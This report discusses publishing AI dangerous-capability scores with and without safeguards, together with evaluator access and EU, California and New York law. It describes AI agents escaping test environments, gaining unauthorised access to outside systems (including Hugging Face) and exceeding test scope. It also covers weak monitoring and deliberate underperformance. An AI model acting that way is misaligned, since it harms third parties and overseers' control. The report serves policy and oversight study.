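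The jailbreak score estimates what a skilled user could get from the product, though someone who found a better jailbreak could get more. This score is higher than the score for plain requests but lower than the helpful-only score, so the safeguards still blocked part of the model's ability during this attack.

The confidence intervals account only for the limited number of questions, not for the chance that better elicitation would raise all three scores. The gap between the helpful-only score and the plain-request score is 32 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 23 to 41 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Both versions answered the same questions, so the developer could probably narrow this interval by comparing their answers question by question.

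### Objections to publishing both results

Published results might help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of information that would be dangerous to publish: instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons, details of critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. An overall score contains none of these, but it could still draw an attacker's attention to a promising method or show which model is most worth stealing. A detailed breakdown of refusals could also show where a product's safeguards are weakest.

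Attackers can estimate a hosted product's post-mitigation score by using the product, and they can test an open-weight model with and without safeguards. They cannot easily measure a closed model's ability without its safeguards, so developers have the most reason to withhold that score. But defenders need it too. For example, a company that screens DNA orders should know if a model can design sequences that get past its checks. Developers can reduce the risk of publishing results by combining narrow topics into one score and by fixing a known jailbreak before publishing its success rate.

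A helpful-only model is also a target for theft or misuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use one to help carry out a cyberattack. This danger comes from making and sharing the model, so publishing its score adds little risk for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already make helpful-only versions for their own tests. But a rule that required pre-mitigation results from every developer could lead less secure companies to create such models for the first time.

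Access to a model with fewer safeguards can spread well beyond a small testing team. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The lapse involved missing classifiers rather than the theft of a helpful-only model, but it shows why a developer needs to track everyone who can use an unprotected version.

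Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, then probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on the developer's servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts with limited permissions and activity logs. Developers could also delete the helpful-only copy after testing. Suppressing refusals while the model runs, as Epifantsev and colleagues did with two small models, might avoid needing a second set of weights.

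Testing without safeguards can cause harm even when nobody steals the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used in the released products, as is standard in such tests. An evaluation partner had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

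AISI had a similar problem when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. The harm in these cases happened during testing, so it is a reason to isolate test systems but not to withhold the scores.

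Developers may also worry that a pre-mitigation score will make a protected product look more dangerous than it is. A headline giving only Larch 3's pre-mitigation score of 62% would mislead people about what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but printing the post-mitigation score of 30% beside it would largely solve the problem. The concern mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals themselves.

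Competition is the harder problem, because a developer that publishes a high pre-mitigation score may look worse than a rival that publishes only a low post-mitigation one, even if the rival's model is more dangerous. Developers therefore have little incentive to be the first to publish pre-mitigation scores. If all developers reported both scores, openness would no longer put one of them at a disadvantage.

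Testing twice also takes time. An automated benchmark is quick to repeat, but creating a helpful-only version requires extra training, and expert marking or uplift studies can take weeks. Developers can save effort by testing the safeguarded model first. If it refuses almost nothing and gives complete answers, its score is a good estimate of the model's ability, and developers can postpone the helpful-only run. They should run both versions when refusals are common or when the result could change a decision about release or security.

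### Ways to withhold sensitive details

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI recommend requiring developers to give approved government bodies their results both with and without safeguards. They also want standard test methods and a minimum level of detail in public reports, which could still be less detailed than the reports the government receives.

| Approach | What the public learns | What the public cannot check |
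|---|---|---|
| Threshold verdict only | Whether the developer thinks the model crossed a threshold | How close the model came, and whether refusals affected the result |
| Redaction | The rest of the report, and ideally what kind of information is missing | The removed evidence |
| Confidential report to a government | At most, that a government has the results | The results and the methods |
| Outside attestation | An independent judgement of the withheld evidence | The evidence behind that judgement |

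A threshold verdict gives attackers the least information, but it also makes it hard for others to prepare. If the threshold is 80%, models that score 51% and 79% get the same verdict, although the next version of the second model is much more likely to cross the threshold. Developers can also base the verdict partly on caution, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

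Redaction preserves much more information, especially when it covers the test questions instead of the scores. STREAM blacks out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps in one of its sample questions. A reader can still see what kind of task the model faced, how long a good answer was, and that the question was about average in difficulty. Developers could report both scores on such a test without revealing anything an attacker could follow.

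Redaction is less satisfactory when it removes the evidence for the main conclusion. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

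Such a statement takes little effort and helps readers judge how far to trust the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a more reassuring one, that nothing redacted was important to the conclusions except where noted. Developers could add a similar statement to their model reports, naming any dangerous capability result they left out and the reason.

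A confidential report lets a government compare developers' full results, including jailbreak methods that nobody should publish. It works only if the government has staff who can interpret the tests and the power to act on the results. Outside scientists cannot check the report for errors, and the public cannot tell whether the government overlooked a problem. Confidential reporting is therefore best suited to attack methods and test questions, and it is a poor reason to withhold every score.

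With outside attestation, an independent party reads the withheld material and publishes an opinion on it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for sensitive details, and STREAM gives developers credit for it. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An attestation is most useful when specific. For Larch 3, an evaluator could confirm that the 62% came from a version that refused only two questions, and that the testers' jailbreak attempts were competent.

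In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on opaque judgement. She points out that companies do not make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Her argument mainly concerns loss of control, where the evidence is hardest to interpret. Dangerous capability scores are easier to verify, because an evaluator can rerun a test and compare the results. Deciding whether a model with those scores is safe enough to release still requires judgement, so the public needs to see the reasoning as well as the verdict.

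Evaluators should also describe their own methods, because otherwise their attestation is just another unexplained claim. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that they explain the purpose of a test, the uses it is meant to inform, and the measures, data and procedures behind it.

### Levels of access for outside evaluators

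An evaluator can vouch only for what the developer lets it examine. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time for testing.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the developer's tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning; use checkpoints and helpful-only versions; switch classifiers on and off | Brief statements about the internal tests and any conflicting results | At least 20 working days |
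| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model on custom data, see the probabilities of its possible words, and see how the classifiers respond | Detailed descriptions of methods | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, fine-tune it in more flexible ways, and test the classifiers directly | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

Helpful-only access belongs to AL1, the lowest level, even though the model is sensitive. The levels depend partly on how far an evaluator can see inside the model. An evaluator using a helpful-only version through an ordinary interface sees only its answers and reasoning, and never needs a copy of the weights.

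AL1 is therefore enough to produce results both with and without safeguards. An evaluator can test the helpful-only version, then the released version with its classifiers off, then the released version with them on. Comparing the three separates the effect of refusal training from that of the classifiers. If the evaluator has no special access before release, the product's safeguards can hide the model's full ability, and the evaluator cannot discover a danger in time to affect the release.

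Confirming the developer's own results is harder. At AL1, the evaluator receives only brief statements about internal tests, while full reports and transcripts come with AL3. An evaluator with AL1 access could therefore measure its own pair of scores but might not be able to explain why they differed from the developer's. To help with this, the developer could share the transcripts of one benchmark without giving access to the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues allow for such combinations and do not expect companies to offer the same level of access in every respect.

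AL2 matters most for open-weight models and fine-tuning services, because it lets the evaluator retrain the model as an attacker would. Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could already offer this level of access safely. They based their levels on public information and on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so developers may in practice give evaluators more access than they found. Evaluators often get little time, however. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

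More access does not always improve an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, their access to a model and the number of questions they could ask. More questions and larger auditors helped more than deeper access when estimating unfair differences between groups. But deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different input.

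The substitution test is relevant to pre- and post-mitigation results because evaluators using a developer's interface have to trust that they are querying the stated version of the model. The test used small classifiers, so the finding may not carry over to frontier systems. Also, if the released model refuses every time, asking it more questions would not replace testing a helpful-only version.

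Limited access can weaken even an investigation of a serious incident. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

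Anthropic has since begun to offer much broader access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. It said that some safety information could help malicious users or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

### How private evidence changed METR's assessment

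Outside readers may judge a developer differently once they see what it withheld. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August 2026 report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, before the broader access began. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

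Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The withheld examples didn't change the overall verdict, but they changed how much the safeguards contributed to it. That difference will matter more as models improve. If risk is low mainly because a model's capabilities are limited, weak monitoring could become a much more serious problem with a more capable model. Someone who had read only the public report might have expected the monitoring to compensate for the added capability.

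The review concerned misalignment, not biological weapons or paired capability scores, so it is indirect evidence about what dangerous capability reports leave out. But developers also rely on monitoring to stop malicious users, so a public report that overstates how well the monitoring works will also lead readers to overestimate the protection behind a post-mitigation result.

METR found another difference in November, when it had the private risk report and much other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

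*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording about how much AI sped up its research. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but would have been equally consistent with 1.5.

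## What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to report results both with and without safeguards, but it is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to compare the risks a model poses when its safeguards are working with the risks it poses when its abilities are fully drawn out. They send this comparison to a regulator but don't have to publish it. California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but neither state specifies whether to assess the model with or without its safeguards.

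### From "with and without" to "fully elicited"

The code is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in the Act for developers of the most advanced models, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The Act gives few details about how to test for these risks, and the code is meant to provide more.

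The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an early draft, had the clearest wording. Under Measure 5.2, signatories would have committed to comparing a model's assessed risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations", describing the safeguards, and discussing their limitations. The draft suggested tracking the share of identified risks for which a developer made this comparison, with a target of 100%.

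In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues cited this draft as evidence that governments could realistically require results both with and without safeguards. They warned that later drafts might not keep the wording.

The final code, released in July 2025, dropped the 100% target. Measure 7.3, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for a comparison between the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited".

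The new phrase is stricter in one respect, because eliciting a model fully means working to get its best performance. Under the draft's wording, a developer could have complied by switching off the safeguards and asking each question once. But the final wording no longer explicitly requires developers to switch off the safeguards. A developer could argue that it had fully elicited the safeguarded model with good prompts and tools, even though the model still refused some questions. Whether that argument works depends on the code's rules for elicitation.

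### What the testers have to do

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the chance that a test misses an ability or that the model deliberately underperforms. Examples include more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use.

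The safeguards that testers must defeat depend on the attacker. If a scenario involves a skilled jailbreaker, the testers need jailbreaks of similar quality. If it involves theft of the model, they need to do what a thief would do, including retraining the model to stop it refusing. The code's security rules describe one kind of outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group could remove refusal training from a stolen model, since researchers have done so with only dozens of examples. A developer that considers such a theft plausible can't treat a test in which the model often refused as full elicitation.

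Other passages support this reading. Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The glossary defines "model" to include the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. A model's risks therefore include those of a helpful-only copy on the developer's own servers.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should also have access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The words "if it exists" mean that a developer need not build a helpful-only model. A developer without one still has to match a capable attacker, so it would need another way to suppress refusals.

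Testing the safeguards is a separate duty under Appendix 3.3. Signatories must find out whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The tests must include attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, so a score of 0% on plain requests would not be enough on its own. The more the developer relies on the safeguards to justify a release, the more thorough the tests must be.

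### Comparing risks without comparing scores

Measure 7.3 requires a comparison of risks, and the code allows risk estimates to be labels such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. A developer could therefore rate biological risk as moderate with safeguards and critical without them, but not report scores for any test under both conditions.

Labels can also hide a large difference between two scores, as OpenAI's matching risk levels for o3-mini did.

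Another part of the same measure partly fixes this by requiring signatories to send all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how they elicited the model, and describe how scores compare "across the model versions". A developer that ran a virology test on both a helpful-only model and the released one should therefore report both scores. But the code does not require the developer to run the same test on both. Repeating a test with different safeguards appears only in the glossary, as one example of how to show that a result is sound.

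The developer must also include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These could reveal refusals that the summary leaves out. Five random examples would have about an 83% chance of including at least one refusal if the model refused 30% of the questions (1 − 0.7⁵), but only about a 23% chance if it refused 5%. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for a larger sample.

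The code relaxes several of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. Google's argument that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro would address only the capability part of this test.

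### What reaches the regulator and what reaches the public

The AI Office receives the full model report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Signatories normally have to provide it by the time they put the model on the market. If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send the report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version at once. The interim version must justify the release and describe any important changes in the wider risks, but it doesn't have to include the comparison in Measure 7.3. The AI Office could therefore receive that comparison three weeks after customers start using the model.

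The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary includes a high-level description of the results and safeguards, but companies may remove material that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish one for a "similarly safe or safer" model. CSET criticises these limits for greatly reducing public scrutiny.

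Outside evaluators could publish pre-mitigation results that a developer had kept out of its own summary. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This duty also has an exception for similarly safe models. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions and publish their findings, but can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer if the findings would materially increase the risk.

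Much depends on how many evaluators a company accepts and what it lets them do. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

### Who has signed, and what the EU has enforced

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains these testing rules. Meta refused to sign any of it, complaining that the code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list either. The rules on comparing results with and without safeguards therefore don't bind several of the main developers of open-weight models, for which a pre-mitigation result matters most.

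These companies must still comply with the AI Act if they offer its most heavily regulated models in Europe, but they can show compliance in another way. CSET expects the code to indicate how much rigour regulators will want from them.

CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the code as showing compliance with the Act. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that signs the code and follows it should have an easier time with the regulator, but the regulator can still find that it broke the law.

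The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, notes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under the EU AI Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date as 1 September.

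The Commission took a harder tone after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many of these incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security.

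None of these reported steps concerns missing or misleading capability results with and without safeguards. In November, the signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises were still urging the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results.

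The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter raised a similar concern in 2025, when they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. A regulator needs people who can tell whether a developer has fully elicited a model's capabilities.

### California's SB 53

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. It did not explicitly require results with and without safeguards, but Bowen and colleagues thought that guidance from a board the bill would have created might have added this requirement.

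SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. Its central rules are in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in an ordinary system card.

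According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to both states' rules, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large developer is one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Section 22757.12 does not specify which version of the model the developer must assess, how it should treat refusals, or whether the summary must contain any scores. A developer that tested only the safeguarded product could summarise those tests and appear to have met the publication duty.

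The law's rules on frameworks come closer to requiring a pre-mitigation test. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and how it applies mitigations based on the results. This order makes the most sense if the developer measures the capabilities before relying on the safeguards, but the law leaves the method to the developer.

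A large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to testing a model version with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals. If OpenAI's SB 53 framework includes that promise, skipping the test would breach the law. A company that made only vague promises would have no such duty. A developer can weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

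SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could cover a helpful-only model kept for research. But developers only have to summarise the assessments they have made, and the law does not list which versions of a model they must assess.

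### Whether a safeguarded score alone could mislead

SB 53 also bars developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. The ban does not apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless claim could still break the law.

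Suppose a model answers 5% of the questions in a biological weapons test with its safeguards on and 80% with them off. The table applies the wording of the ban to four statements the developer might publish. A court could read the law differently.

| Published statement | What the developer knows | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "With its safeguards on, the model scored 5%" | The model scored 80% without them | True and properly labelled, so probably lawful unless the surrounding text implies that the model lacks the ability |
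| "The model scored 5%" | The model scored 80% without its safeguards | Could be misleading, because readers may take the score as a measure of ability |
| "The model cannot help with this task" | The model scored 80% without its safeguards | False, and the developer would struggle to show good faith |
| "The model cannot help with this task" | It never tested the model without safeguards | Possibly false; the defence depends on whether relying on the 5% score was reasonable |

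The statement also has to be materially misleading. A gap between 5% and 80% would probably qualify, since it could change how a company protects the model's weights or how a DNA supplier screens its orders, but a gap between 60% and 65% probably would not. A benchmark score alone may not be a statement about catastrophic risk, but it becomes part of one when the developer uses it to argue that a release is safe.

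The case against publishing only the safeguarded score is stronger for an open-weight model, because anyone can remove the safeguards. The score and its label, "with its safeguards on", would still be accurate, but if the developer concluded from that score that the release carried little catastrophic risk, the conclusion could mislead.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in SB 53, which could discourage some developers from testing their models without safeguards. A company that runs such a test and finds a dangerous ability must then be careful about what it says publicly, while a company that never runs the test can more easily claim that it acted in good faith. The requirement that a statement be reasonable limits this effect, especially as helpful-only testing becomes normal practice. A large developer that signed the EU code would find it particularly hard to argue in California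 that it had no reason to test what its model could do when fully elicited.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer could use this rule to withhold a helpful-only score that might help attackers, though readers would then know that something was missing.

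The law asks for summaries, which necessarily leave things out, so a developer could argue that a score it never put into the document is not a redaction and needs no explanation. That argument weakens the protection, but it would not excuse a misleading summary. The redaction rule lets developers remove information but does not suspend the ban on misleading statements about what remains. A developer that withholds the 80% score should at least state that the 5% score was measured with safeguards in place.

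### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has sued an AI company over its statements about safety, though not over capability scores. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced a case against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored.

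The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. An argument based on SB 53 is still possible, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. The complaint shows that the state can challenge safety statements under older laws, which apply to companies of any size.

Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory incident reporting under SB 53, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so an accident during a pre-mitigation test can fall outside the reporting rules even if it harms another company.

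In the lawsuit, the California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards from its models while experimenting with and training them. Developers have to do this to get a pre-mitigation result, but the complaint is about the lack of containment and oversight. The office alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

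Isolating tests of models without safeguards, and keeping monitoring on during them, is safer for a developer, both legally and practically, than stopping those tests to reduce legal risk. Monitoring need not block the model's answers to the test questions, so it does not lower the score.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act will apply almost the same rules from January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, amendments aligned its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports with California's. Large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but the firm mentions no requirement to test or report on a version without safeguards. Developers can be penalised for making false statements or failing to follow their own frameworks, so a published promise to test a helpful-only model could become binding in New York too.

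New York can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. Both limits are small for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

The most important difference in New York's law is that it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Every three months, the office will receive confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models. It can also make rules, including additional requirements for reporting or publication, so it could require results with and without safeguards even if the legislature passes no new law. For example, it could require companies to report both scores confidentially and let them publish only a summary.

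Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, starting in 2028. Critics of the EU's rules worry that regulators mostly depend on what companies declare, and audits could help with that. Their value for capability results will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would look for a helpful-only test if the company had promised one there. An auditor who also checks whether the tests were adequate could object that refusals had lowered a score. In either case, the public would see results both with and without safeguards only if the auditor or the company published them.

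The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is only a proposal, so it creates no duty to test or report. Mills describes another federal bill, introduced by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in September 2026, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Whatever the penalty, a law or the rules made under it would have to specify the model version to make clear which results developers must report to the government.

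Legislators who want to require results both with and without safeguards could start from the second EU draft and fill its gaps. They could require developers to run the same test on a version of the model that almost never refuses and on the released product, with testers trying to bypass the product's safeguards. They could also ask for the score and refusal rate from each test.

### The duties compared

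The table separates what developers must test, what they must tell a regulator and what they must publish. The entries for the EU code apply to companies that have signed its safety chapter.

| Rule | Duty to test | Duty to tell a regulator | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the most advanced models and reduce systemic risks; the Act leaves the details to the code or another method | Report serious incidents | No duty to publish capability results among the four main duties |
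| EU code of practice | Elicit the model as fully as relevant attackers could, and test the safeguards under attack; no duty to build a helpful-only version | Full report comparing the risks with safeguards and with the model fully elicited, plus all relevant evaluation results | High-level summary, only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Follow the developer's own published framework; no model version specified | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results; no model version specified |
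| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follow the developer's own published framework | Confidential summaries of internal-use assessments every three months; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same kind of framework and summaries as in California; the new office may add requirements |
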